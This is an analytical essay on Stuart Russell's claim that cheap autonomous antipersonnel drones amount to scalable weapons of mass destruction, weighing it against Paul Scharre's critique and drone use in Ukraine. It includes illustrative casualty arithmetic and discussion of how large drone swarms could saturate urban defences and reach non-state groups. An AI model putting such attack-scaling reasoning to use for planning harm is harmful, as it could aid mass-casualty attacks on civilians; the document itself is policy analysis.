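# Stuart Russell's argument that autonomous weapons are scalable weapons of mass destruction

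## What Russell claims and how he came to claim it

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the leading university textbook on artificial intelligence. Since 2015 he has campaigned for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack people without a human operator choosing the victims. His main argument is that if a weapon needs no operator, a handful of people can launch as many as they can buy. Small, cheap antipersonnel drones would then be weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a label that usually covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological arms. Other campaigners usually argue from law or morality, saying that machines will mistake civilians for soldiers or that no machine should decide who dies.

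### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used what is now the usual definition of autonomous weapons: weapon systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) excerpts the report in its casebook.

Russell explains autonomy with a chess program, most fully in his 2022 article for Issues in Science and Technology, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The programmer writes the code and presses start but does not choose the moves. The game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, and the program works out from that position which enemy piece to take. An autonomous weapon likewise chooses its target from what its camera picks up after launch. No person has identified and approved that particular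 target, either beforehand or when the weapon detects it. The argument requires only this kind of autonomy, not self-awareness or malice.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a human operator picks the target over a video link. Missile defences choose their own targets, but Russell excludes them too because they shoot at missiles, which makes them autonomous but not lethal.

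This still leaves a broad category. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on keeping control of AI, Russell says the clearest existing example is probably the Israeli Harop, a loitering munition with a ten-foot wingspan. It circles an area for hours until it detects a target that meets set criteria, such as a radar signal or the shape of a tank, and then destroys it. Russell's argument about mass destruction concerns a much narrower class of autonomous weapons that are meant to kill individual people and are too small to destroy vehicles or buildings. He is right that autonomous weapons already exist, but the Harop is not evidence that these small antipersonnel ones do.

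Not all governments have accepted the definition. In the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, Russell complained that Britain reserves the word "autonomous" for machines that can grasp higher-level intent, and so renounces only weapons that may never exist. He had offered the Dutch parliament a more practical approach in *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to the Tweede Kamer* (2019). He asked whether a person who knows enough about the individual situation decides on each attack. He also asked whether the number of attacks can grow independently of the number of people launching them, and his whole case develops from that question.

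In the pages on weapons in *Human Compatible*, the danger Russell describes comes from people using the weapons as intended, not from armed machines turning on humanity. He does worry about losing control of AI, and most of the book is about that, but he writes that the existential risk does not come mainly from "simple-minded killer robots", which may need less intelligence than a self-driving car. He connected the two worries more closely when he spoke to diplomats in 2015. According to The New Atlantis (2015), he also asked them whether it was wise to start arming AI given long-term doubts about controlling it. That concern plays little part in later versions of his argument.

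Russell does not oppose military AI in general. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he said he accepts uses including surveillance, intelligence analysis, logistics and defensive weaponry. He told the Lords committee that people whose taxes pay someone to die in their defence can hardly claim a moral position in refusing to help protect that person.

### The worry about accidents, and why he left it behind

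In February 2013 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch emailed Russell asking him to support a new campaign against "killer robots". The email raised the possibility of a robot shooting children playing with toy guns. Russell, somewhat puzzled, replied by suggesting a code of conduct for computer scientists. The same year, Heyns warned that autonomous weapons might fail to distinguish civilians from combatants, a distinction the laws of war require any attacker to make. By Russell's account in Issues in Science and Technology, this worry about accidental targeting was one of the main reasons governments took up the subject.

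They took it up in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols that restrict or ban particular weapons. It had 121 member states by June 2015, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015) for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The treaty's members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a new protocol.

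Russell spoke to the second of these meetings on 13 April 2015. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped to shape US policy on autonomous weapons and later became one of Russell's main critics, sat on the same panel. Russell told the delegates that autonomy was easy to define and that AI was advancing fast enough to call for action soon. Welsh (2015) reported in *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer robots'* that Russell wanted delegates to consider the consequences of a robotic arms race, and thought that whether robots could comply with the laws of war was the wrong question. A correspondent for The New Atlantis, who was there as a campaigner, heard Russell ask what the end point of the arms race would be and whether humanity would want it. Russell added that physics, not AI, would limit what the weapons could do.

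He has since called the focus on accidental targeting a strategic mistake. Governments can answer objections about poor aim by saying that aim will improve. The American and British delegations have generally done so, arguing that automated target recognition will be faster and more precise than people and will spare civilians. Greece's delegation raised the same difficulty at the 2015 meeting when, according to Wareham, it asked what legal basis a ban would have if the weapons could fully comply with the law.

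Russell answers that both sides were assuming autonomous weapons would do the jobs that soldiers and piloted drones do now. In *Robots in war*, a World Economic Forum article, Russell (2016) compared this to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they would once have thrown spears. Other people may use the weapons, more often and for other purposes, and better recognition helps those who want to kill civilians.

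Russell's appeal to national self-interest was also tactical, because he doubted that moral arguments would move governments that distrust one another's morals. By his own account, the speech made him very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British, whom he most needed to persuade.

I don't think "strategic mistake" quite survives Russell's own later evidence, though.

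Russell told the Lords committee in 2023 that autonomous weapons had arrived more slowly than most AI researchers expected, partly because officials feared breaking the laws of war. The violation they feared most, he said, was a failure to tell civilians from combatants. This older concern seems to have delayed the weapons, even if it cannot support a permanent ban.

### How the weapons became "weapons of mass destruction"

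Russell's later accounts suggest that the WMD label dates from the Geneva speech. In Issues in Science and Technology he describes preparing for the 2015 meeting and concluding that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction. He may well have thought so at the time, but Welsh, Wareham and the correspondent of The New Atlantis all wrote about the speech within weeks, and none of them reports the phrase. The closest remark in Wareham's account is from China's delegation, which said two days later that nobody could yet tell whether such weapons would be conventional or WMD.

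The phrase is also missing from Russell's May 2015 comment in Nature, though most of the idea is there. He foresaw platforms "in the millions", against which people would have no defence.

Two months later, on 28 July, he and other AI researchers released an open letter at a large AI conference, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. By Russell's later count, 4,667 AI researchers signed it, along with nearly 27,000 other people. The signatories predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead with developing these weapons, an arms race would follow and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords intent on ethnic cleansing through the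 black market. The letter focuses on the spread of autonomous weapons and does not describe them as WMD.

An editor or contributor at Scientific American used the label in an August 2015 headline, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. *Robots in war*, from January 2016, seems to be the earliest piece under Russell's own name to use it. The label appears there in the subtitle, as a question about whether robots are the next weapons of mass destruction.

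The open letter used the Kalashnikov to illustrate what autonomous weapons would become, but the 2016 article uses it as a contrast. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only with a million soldiers to carry them and something like a nation-state to support the soldiers, whereas a million autonomous weapons need just a few people to acquire and program them. Russell still drew on both comparisons in 2023, when he told the Lords committee that the weapons could match the lethal effect of a hydrogen bomb and yet proliferate as small arms do.

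### *Slaughterbots*

Russell had meanwhile decided that speeches and letters were not getting his point across. He told Crowder that a very senior US Defense Department official had assured him, in all seriousness, that experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell reasoned that if this official had misunderstood the concern so badly, probably everybody else had too, and that a video might make it clear.

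Russell wrote a one-page treatment for *Slaughterbots*, a film that runs for just under eight minutes. The film company Space Digital turned the treatment into a script, which he said kept little of his original, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, paid for the production. In one storyline, the head of a fictional arms manufacturer gives a sales talk on stage, where he has a tiny face-recognising drone destroy a mannequin's head and then pitches selective mass attacks. In the other, unknown attackers use such drones to murder members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. Russell appears only in a closing segment, where he tells viewers that people can still prevent all this. Scott's *Reith, Russell, and the Robots* overstates his part by crediting him with narrating the film.

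*Slaughterbots* premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017. Crowder said hundreds of thousands of people had watched it within weeks, and Russell later said millions had. CNN ran an article calling it the year's most nightmarish, dystopian film. Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the film's fictional sales talk was real, while the Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Scharre published a critique of the film, the film-makers replied, and he answered them in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). A sequel to the film came out in 2021.

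The film is useful for showing the argument's assumptions, but it provides no evidence for them, since its drones are entirely computer-generated. For example, the salesman boasts that nothing can stop his product. When Crowder asked whether Russell agreed, Russell replied that of course a salesman would say that, then added that he knew of no effective countermeasures himself.

### The argument at full length

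*Human Compatible* contains the most careful version of the argument. Russell writes there that it may seem obvious that machines should not decide to kill people, but that this does not always persuade governments seeking strategic superiority. He offers scalability as the more convincing reason. In computer science, a process is scalable if doing a million times more of it requires little more than a million times more hardware. Google answers billions of searches a day with millions of computers, but it does not need millions of employees. Russell argues that killing would scale in the same way "precisely because the weapons are autonomous", whereas each rifle or piloted drone needs a person.

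He then argues that the weapons are more tempting to use than nuclear bombs. They leave property intact, and an attacker can aim them at one part of a population, such as an ethnic group or the followers of a religion whose members are recognisable by sight. The world has treated any use of a nuclear weapon since 1945 as a catastrophe to avoid, but attacks with small drones could grow from a hundred deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing a comparable threshold.

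In 2021 Russell brought the argument to a far larger audience through the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual radio series. He gave the second of his four lectures, on AI in warfare, in Manchester that November. Scott objected that the BBC had given a campaigner the authority of an impartial expert, and calculated that Russell spoke for about 74 per cent of the programme. He also faulted the lecture for ignoring likelier military uses of AI, such as supply and planning. Those complaints are fair, given the lecture's general title, but they don't address Russell's reasoning about scale, and Scott grants that Russell is not wrong to discuss the risks.

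In the 2022 article, Russell acknowledges that people still dispute the definition of WMD, but thinks the label plainly fits anything that lets one person at a keyboard kill a million others with a single instruction. He had earlier made a stronger claim to the Dutch parliament, calling the weapons' potential as scalable WMD an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy".

That claims too much. Autonomy by definition removes the need for someone to supervise each weapon. It does not settle what the weapons would cost, whether anything could stop them or who would own them. Russell has also narrowed the claim himself: he told Crowder that anyone launching only a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, so the argument depends on attacks in the thousands or more. He has never set it out as a numbered list, but his statements between 2015 and 2023 come to this:

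1. Autonomy removes the need for operators, so a few people can launch any number of weapons.
2. Small antipersonnel weapons become cheap and plentiful once industry mass-produces them.
3. Defences fail against attacks on that scale.
4. The weapons reach people who would use them on civilians, whether terrorists, criminal groups or governments.
5. Small antipersonnel autonomous weapons are therefore weapons of mass destruction.
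6. A ban would prevent this, chiefly by stopping large-scale manufacture.

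## How removing the operator would let killing scale

Russell explained his Google comparison to Crowder by describing a loop in the company's software: "for i = 1 to 1 billion, do". In step 1 of his argument, each pass through such a loop is an attack on a person.

A remotely piloted drone needs a person's attention on every pass through the loop. In a podcast with Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Zachary Kallenborn, who researches drones and weapons of mass destruction, explained how this limits the number of drones one person can follow. He said a security guard can watch 50 camera feeds because most of them show empty hallways, but one person can follow far fewer drones in a battle, where the drones are moving, people and vehicles come and go, and the enemy is trying to hide. Kallenborn thinks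 limited autonomy is the main thing that has kept groups of drones small, and he and Russell agree on this step of the argument.

The comparison with Google is looser than Russell makes it sound, though. A Google server answers queries for years, while a weapon that explodes on its target works once, so the attacker has to build another for every attempt. Google also employs well over 100,000 people. Russell wrote in 2016 that a million autonomous weapons would need "no human pilots, no support personnel, no medical corps". He is right about the pilots and the medics, but people would still have to make, store and launch the weapons. Autonomy removes one job, the operator's, which would otherwise require another person for nearly every weapon in the air.

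Many older weapons also have no operator after launch. Nobody steers an artillery shell, and a cruise missile can fly itself to coordinates entered beforehand. An attacker can already fire as many of these as he can afford, but he has to know where the target will be, which is easy for a bridge and hard for a person walking around a city. An autonomous weapon can search for the target itself. Step 1 therefore holds if it is narrowed slightly to say that autonomy removes the operator from attacks on people whose exact whereabouts the attacker doesn't know.

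Russell thinks removing the operator gives an attacker little advantage on a small scale. He told Crowder that an attacker would run out of pilots only when tens of thousands were needed. In a May 2022 World Economic Forum article, *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, he wrote that small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons would be not very different from piloted ones. He expected either kind to raise the death toll of a single atrocity from tens to hundreds.

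The war in Ukraine has undermined that concession. Jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, and pilots have become prime targets (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, The New York Times). Armies therefore have good reason to want autonomy even for a single drone. This supports Russell's larger argument, because armies will develop the software for ordinary military reasons, even if nobody is planning a massacre, and copying it costs almost nothing.

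### Why a weapon that often fails would be good enough

Russell told Crowder that the weapon would have to be only 90 per cent reliable, and that even 50 per cent would be fine. In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell (2022) used 80 per cent and called it perfectly adequate by military standards, but he didn't cite a particular standard. He contrasts the weapon with a self-driving car, which he says must not make any mistakes.

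Russell thought in 2017 that an autonomous weapon would probably be easier to build than a self-driving car, partly because its mistakes matter less to its user. A car has to get thousands of junctions right, and misreading one may kill its passenger. If a cheap weapon misreads a doorway and crashes, the attacker loses only the weapon.

If failures did matter, he adds, the attacker could send three weapons instead of one. If each works 80 per cent of the time, all three will fail less than 1 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, all three will fail one time in eight. These figures hold only if the failures are independent, and weapons running the same software will tend to fail in the same conditions. Kallenborn raised a related problem on the podcast, which is that drones can pass on mistakes when they exchange information, so one drone's error may spread to 10,000.

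A weapon can also fail by killing the wrong person. Kallenborn pointed out that even a tiny error rate could produce many errors across 10,000 drones. An army trying to obey the laws of war could not accept being wrong about one victim in five, but someone trying to kill as many people in a city as possible would consider almost no victim a mistake. The low reliability in Russell's figures is therefore enough for the massacres his argument is about, though not for lawful combat.

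### A worked example

A simple formula shows what Russell means by scaling:

deaths = number launched × share that arrive × share of those that kill

Suppose an attacker launches a million autonomous weapons, a quarter of them arrive, and half of those kill one person each. The attack would kill 1,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 125,000 people, even though seven in eight weapons would kill no one. These rates are invented for illustration, and the calculation is not Russell's.

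At the same rates, 100,000 weapons would kill 12,500 people and 10,000 would kill 1,250. If better defences halved the share that arrive, a million weapons would kill 62,500 people, and the attacker could get back to 125,000 by launching two million. Losing a fixed share of the weapons lowers the death toll but leaves it proportional to the number launched. Russell's argument can therefore allow for very high failure rates, but it depends on the weapons being cheap.

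In a real attack, people would take shelter once they understood what was happening, so later weapons would kill fewer people than earlier ones. Russell's scenario avoids this by having all the weapons attack at once, so the speed of the launch matters as much as the number of weapons.

Several weapons may also strike the same person. If the 125,000 weapons that work each pick a victim at random from 200,000 people in the open, about 93,000 people would die. Doubling the launch would add only about 50,000 deaths. Drones that shared information could avoid some of this duplication, but they would need to form a true swarm, in which drones adjust to one another, and that is harder to achieve than launching many separate weapons. Russell's remedy for unreliability, sending several weapons after each victim, also reduces the number of deaths per weapon. With three weapons assigned to each victim,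 a million weapons can kill at most about 333,000 people.

Factories can also make only so many weapons, and people can launch only so many at a time. So deaths would rise more slowly than the number of weapons, and Russell's claim of simple proportionality is too strong. But even if all these effects together cut the figure in the example by nine-tenths, 12,500 people would still die. Step 2 covers whether anyone could get hold of hundreds of thousands of such weapons, which matters more than exactly how deaths rise with the number of weapons.

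### How small and how cheap

Russell gave his most specific price in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons & Info-Wars*, a 2017 interview with the AI news site Synced. He said that mass-produced micro-drones cost $20 to $50 each and that one truckload could wipe out a medium-sized city. He used the present tense, but no autonomous weapon was on sale at anything like that price, so the figure makes sense only as a guess about what such drones would cost if mass-produced.

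On the 2021 podcast, Russell used the example of the Kargu, a Turkish drone about the size of a football, whose maker advertises autonomous attack and face recognition. He imagined someone buying "a couple of hundred thousand" of them to destroy a city or an ethnic group. In the Issues article a year later, he described a scenario he calls speculative, in which the weapon could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and a shipping container could hold a million.

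Russell is most candid about the weapons' size in his World Economic Forum article from the same spring. He says full autonomy still needed so much onboard processing and power that it was possible only in relatively large quadcopters, about 50 centimetres across. He expected special-purpose chips to shrink the weapons to a few centimetres, and the figure of a million per container depends on that reduction.

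Whether a million weapons could fit in one shipping container depends very heavily on their size. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each weapon would have a space roughly four centimetres on a side. If a 50-centimetre quadcopter needs a box 15 centimetres high, the same container holds fewer than 2,000, and a million would fill more than 500 containers. A government could manage that, but it is far more than one truckload.

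Russell tends to move between two weapons, and neither has all the properties that step 2 requires. The Kargu exists, but it can destroy vehicles, so it falls outside the small antipersonnel class that his argument is about, and he gives no price for it. The other is a tiny weapon that would cost $20 to $50 and fit a million to a container, but it was a projection in 2017 and was still one in 2022.

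### What the war in Ukraine has shown

The best-documented recent case of a weapon choosing its own target comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officers and drone experts interviewed by Kramer said that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, but that the drone itself picked its exact target, most likely propane tanks, as it approached.

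Their evidence is fairly good. The drones had no antennas that would have let a pilot steer them. The onboard computer was not encrypted, so investigators could read the code and see which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war, but the Times photographed the computers inside two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed that it had made those computers. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

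Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, doubts that this drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people chose the station and decided that the drone would attack gas cylinders, leaving few decisions to the drone. He adds that Israel's Harpy, which homes in on air-defence radars, has long been able to do the same.

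Sparrow is right that the choice was narrow. The drone still counts as an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because it selected a particular object after launch. It also passes the test that matters most for Russell, since the Russians could have sent many more without finding more pilots. The more serious problem for Russell's argument is that the drone was looking for propane tanks and seems to have killed three people because it missed.

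An earlier case would be closer to what Russell fears. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claimed that Ukrainian forces had tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. He said the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, if confirmed. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim, which rests on the word of one drone developer.

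In the Issues article, Russell cites an earlier attack, writing that in 2020 Kargu drones in Libya autonomously "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters. The quoted words come from a UN report, but Russell added "autonomously", and the quotation doesn't show whether software or people chose the targets.

These remain exceptions. Both armies use AI widely for what soldiers call the last mile, in which a human pilot selects the target and the drone then follows it even if the link fails. Meduza reported in August 2026 that this was still the only large-scale use of machine vision in attacks. Russia had been testing drones that select their own targets in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine was running its own tests in Crimea, with no reported deaths.

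### How the forecasts have held up

When Russell prepared for the 2015 Geneva meeting, arms-control campaigners were saying that autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, but his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". Two years later, Russell told Crowder he thought a good team of PhD students and postdocs could take a few months to build a single quadcopter that would enter a building, recognise a particular person's face and hand them a rose. He predicted that a miniaturised, mass-produced weapon would take less than two years, given a wartime effort like the Manhattan Project.

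The forecast of 20 to 30 years was clearly too long, and so was the Russian ambassador's similar forecast in 2017. Less than nine years later, a Russian drone was choosing its own target in Zaporizhzhia. Russell's forecast for the single quadcopter looks sound, since by 2022 commercial drones could fly through dense obstacles and lock onto a specific person.

The two-year forecast is harder to judge because nobody is known to have tried. The closest comparison is the war in Ukraine, where two industrial countries have had strong incentives to replace vulnerable pilots. More than four years after the full-scale invasion, their autonomous drones are still experimental and much larger than a few centimetres across. Perhaps neither country wanted drones that small, since one that can also destroy vehicles is more useful at the front. But Russell's 2022 remark about 50-centimetre quadcopters suggests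 that in 2017 he had also underestimated how hard it would be to shrink the computer.

### How far this is from a million

Groups of armed drones that work together are still small. The Ukrainian company Swarmer designed its software to manage up to 690 drones, but by 2025 it had successfully tested no more than 25 at once. A typical mission used three drones and three people, one of whom ordered the strikes, so it was not autonomous and did not yet save any labour.

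Public reports of larger numbers of drones can be misleading. India showed 75 drones at an army parade and called them autonomous, but Kallenborn doubted how far they worked together. Companies have flown more than 3,000 quadcopters in displays, but a central computer controls them and they don't search for anything. The million drones Kallenborn mentioned from the US Naval Postgraduate School existed only in early modelling.

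President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in October 2024 that Ukraine could produce four million drones a year, so a country at war could plausibly make a million. But nearly all of those drones need a pilot, and they are much bigger than the ones Russell describes. Demand for autonomy is growing. In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, said the country had to field large numbers of AI-powered drones quickly or risk defeat. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using a single AI-guided model, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

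The Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones costs a few hundred dollars, several times what Russell expected a whole weapon to cost. At $300 each, a million of these computers would cost $300 million without the drones, while a million complete weapons would cost $20 million to $50 million by his estimate. Special-purpose chips might close much of that gap, as he expects, but for now, at the higher price, the likely buyers are governments.

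The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was flying in a group of about six, and Kokhanovskyy's unconfirmed test involved ten. A million would be 100,000 times as many as in that test. Nobody has publicly shown a weapon a few centimetres across that finds and kills people on its own.

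## Whether defences would hold and who would get the weapons

A huge launch kills many people only if enough of the weapons get through, and it happens only if someone willing to massacre civilians has them (steps 3 and 4 of Russell's argument). Paul Scharre disputed both steps in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in December 2017, a month after *Slaughterbots* premiered. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. From 2009 to 2012 he led the Pentagon working group behind the US military's first policy on autonomy in weapons, and he now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

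In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Scharre wrote that the film works well as propaganda but fails as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology was feasible, but thought four of the film's assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". These were that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them works, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. The engineer Robert J. Marks quotes this criticism with approval in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018).

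Russell replied point by point in January 2018, with the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark and their colleague Ariel Conn. In his rejoinder that February, which CNAS also posted, Scharre wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how it will turn out. He attributed this as much to sociology, politics and how institutions react as to engineering. That describes the dispute over governments and terrorists well, but whether defences would hold depends more on engineering and money.

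### Why governments would build them

Scharre's wording combines the prediction that governments will mass-produce these drones with the prediction that they will do so in order to have weapons of mass destruction. Russell's argument requires only the first. If an army orders a million small antipersonnel weapons to use against enemy soldiers, someone can later use them to attack a city.

Russell expects the danger to come from small weapons rather than large ones. He told Breaking Defense that an American M1A2 tank costs around $9 million, so there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city than with robotic tanks. Automating tanks and other large weapons would not make them cheap enough for a government to stockpile vast numbers in secret. Russell worries about large autonomous weapons mainly because they would advance the technology and set a precedent for smaller ones.

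Like Ukraine, the United States is buying small attack drones in bulk. The Pentagon's $1 billion Drone Dominance programme is meant to field tens of thousands of cheap one-way attack drones quickly, according to The Cipher Brief. In October 2025 Scharre argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast, for much the same reasons as Russell, that autonomy would encourage armies to field many more drones, though factories, transport and maintenance would limit the number.

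Scharre is less convinced that armies need autonomous weapons to hunt people. He sees no good alternative to autonomy when drones are attacking enemy radars and their communications are jammed. But he argues that people move slowly, so a human operator can usually stay involved in attacks on them. He concedes that jamming in Ukraine gives armies a military reason to automate these attacks too. His objection is better than the one he made in 2017, because it concerns the class of weapon that Russell's argument requires. The Zaporizhzhia strike is fairly consistent with it, since that drone was probably looking for propane tanks rather than people.

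In the same interview, Scharre thought a few autonomous weapons would probably appear on the battlefield over the next five to ten years, and small swarms in perhaps 15 to 20 years. The Zaporizhzhia strike came less than nine months later, which is consistent with his forecast but puts the first cases at the very start of his range.

In an article for the AI Frontiers newsletter, Felix Choussat (2026) argues that some governments would want small autonomous drones specifically as weapons of mass destruction, a part of the prediction that Russell's argument doesn't need. Using the drones indiscriminately is easier than using them on a battlefield, where they have to tell enemies from friends and civilians. He thinks weaker states would be the most tempted, because a state that can't match its enemy's air force could still threaten the enemy's cities.

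Readers debated the article on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*. One objected that armies almost always have to separate combatants from the civilians around them. Another replied that this explains why capable countries haven't mass-produced such drones, but doesn't matter to a state that only wants to threaten civilians. Another objection was that trucks and rifles already exist and kill more people, and the reply was that drones would give states a new deterrent.

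Choussat gives a plausible reason for weak states to want the weapons, since governments don't use trucks to deter their neighbours, and this is enough to weaken Scharre's objection. It is much less clear that the threat would succeed. A deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it, and an enemy that knows about it can spend years preparing defences. It can also threaten to retaliate with all its other weapons.

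### What a defence would have to do

Scharre called the film's picture of helplessness a "farce". He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones. He said chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasures.

Part of this disagreement arises because a defence that can stop most drones may still fail to stop a large attack. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of the weapons that get through kill someone. To keep deaths to 1,000, a city can let through at most 2,000 weapons. The defence can therefore miss one in five weapons if the attacker launches 10,000, but only one in 500 if the attacker launches a million.

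Defenders also run out of ammunition and time. In another invented example, a city that can shoot down 5,000 drones would stop half of an attack by 10,000 but only 0.5 per cent of an attack by a million. A high success rate against small raids is therefore weak evidence of how a defence would perform against a very large one. Walls and wire don't run out, so chicken wire is a more serious suggestion than it sounds. But it protects only the people who are already behind it, and Russell's scenario begins without warning.

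Autonomy can help the defence as well. Scharre pointed out to Rodriguez that warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s, and he expects larger raids to force defenders to automate further. Pilotless interceptor drones might eventually cost little more than the drones they chase. But an attacker can send all its weapons to one city, while the defender has to protect every city that might be attacked. If there are 20 such cities, and interceptors can't get from one to another in time, the defender needs 20 times as many interceptors as any single attack would use up.

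### How defences have performed

Ferguson (2025) cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. Small drones can clearly be lost in large numbers, but the estimate leaves out how many Ukraine flew, so it can't be used to work out how often Russian defences succeeded. Ukraine kept using drones despite the losses, and by late 2024 it could make more than 30 times that number every month. The Russian soldiers were also on a known front and expected drones every day, so their experience is a poor guide to how an unprepared city would cope.

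Jamming is much less useful against autonomous drones because they need no radio link, though it may still disrupt their satellite navigation if they use it. Armies in Ukraine already face other drones that they can't jam because a pilot controls them through a long optical fibre. Trench Art, a newsletter on military technology, describes a Ukrainian prototype that uses spinning razor wire to cut the fibres once they settle on the ground. Nobody outside the project seems to know whether it works. Trench Art cites the prototype as a sign that every measure in drone warfare meets a countermeasure, and Scharre holds the same view. They are probably right over a long war, but each countermeasure takes months to develop, and a surprise attack on a city might last less than an hour.

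Defence is expensive too. The United States may spend around $7.5 billion on counter-drone systems in 2026, according to The Cipher Brief. Spread across a million attacking weapons, that is $7,500 per weapon, while Russell expected each weapon to cost $20 to $50. The comparison is crude, because a gun or a jammer can stop more than one drone and the money also has to cover research and bases around the world. But it does rule out defending cities by firing a costly missile at every drone.

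Scharre's own think tank is now pessimistic about existing defences. CNAS (2025) found them in high demand and short supply. The following February, CNAS (2026) warned that current air defences can manage a few drones, but that autonomous swarms or large raids combining cheap drones with advanced missiles would quickly overwhelm them. This is hard to reconcile with Scharre's "farce", unless he meant only that defences are possible in principle.

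CNAS, though, is mostly concerned with military bases and with drones much larger than Russell's. In January 2024 a single Shahed-101 drone got past the defences of Tower 22, a small base on the border of Syria and Jordan, and hit a housing unit, killing three American soldiers and injuring 40. Chicken wire would have been useless against a Shahed, but it might well stop a drone a few centimetres across, so the attack doesn't show how a city would fare against very small weapons.

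Drone defences can also disrupt a city in peacetime. In February 2026 US authorities suddenly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, after someone fired a directed-energy weapon, which disables drones with a beam, at a suspected threat. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) treats the confusion that followed as a symptom of America's patchwork of drone defences. The episode doesn't show how well the weapon would work against a real attack, but if one use can close a city's airspace, defending every large city this way all year would be very disruptive.

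On present evidence, Russell is right that most cities have no defence that could cope with thousands of small autonomous weapons. But his step 3 also requires that they never acquire one. Nobody has publicly tried to stop such an attack, and whether cities would have a defence by then would depend largely on how long the weapons had been in use before someone attacked a city with them.

### Whether terrorists could get them in bulk

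Scharre wrote that nothing can stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the underlying technology is already everywhere. Yet he trusted governments to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists. The two claims are consistent if quantity is what matters, because a few people in a workshop might adapt a handful of drones but couldn't manufacture a hundred thousand.

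Russell expects non-state groups to buy autonomous weapons. On the 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast, he pointed out that military rifles have reached private hands by the tens of millions, and he saw no reason why small autonomous weapons would be different. Kallenborn answered with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had also tried to make biological weapons but failed, despite having a great deal of money. He thought advanced swarms would spread less easily than simple quadcopters because a group needs skill as well as equipment to use a swarm.

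Each comparison fits a different way of getting the weapons. Aum had to make its own germs because nobody was selling any. A group that bought finished weapons from a corrupt official or a friendly government could skip most of that work, just as people who buy rifles do. Russell's argument also depends only on having many separate weapons, so Kallenborn's doubts about true swarms are not a strong objection to it.

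The comparison with rifles fails because those tens of millions of rifles went to a very large number of owners over several decades. For an attack on Russell's scale, one group would have to collect tens or hundreds of thousands of weapons without any government noticing. At the invented rates in the earlier example, 1,000 weapons bought on the black market would kill 125 people, fewer than some conventional terrorist attacks have killed.

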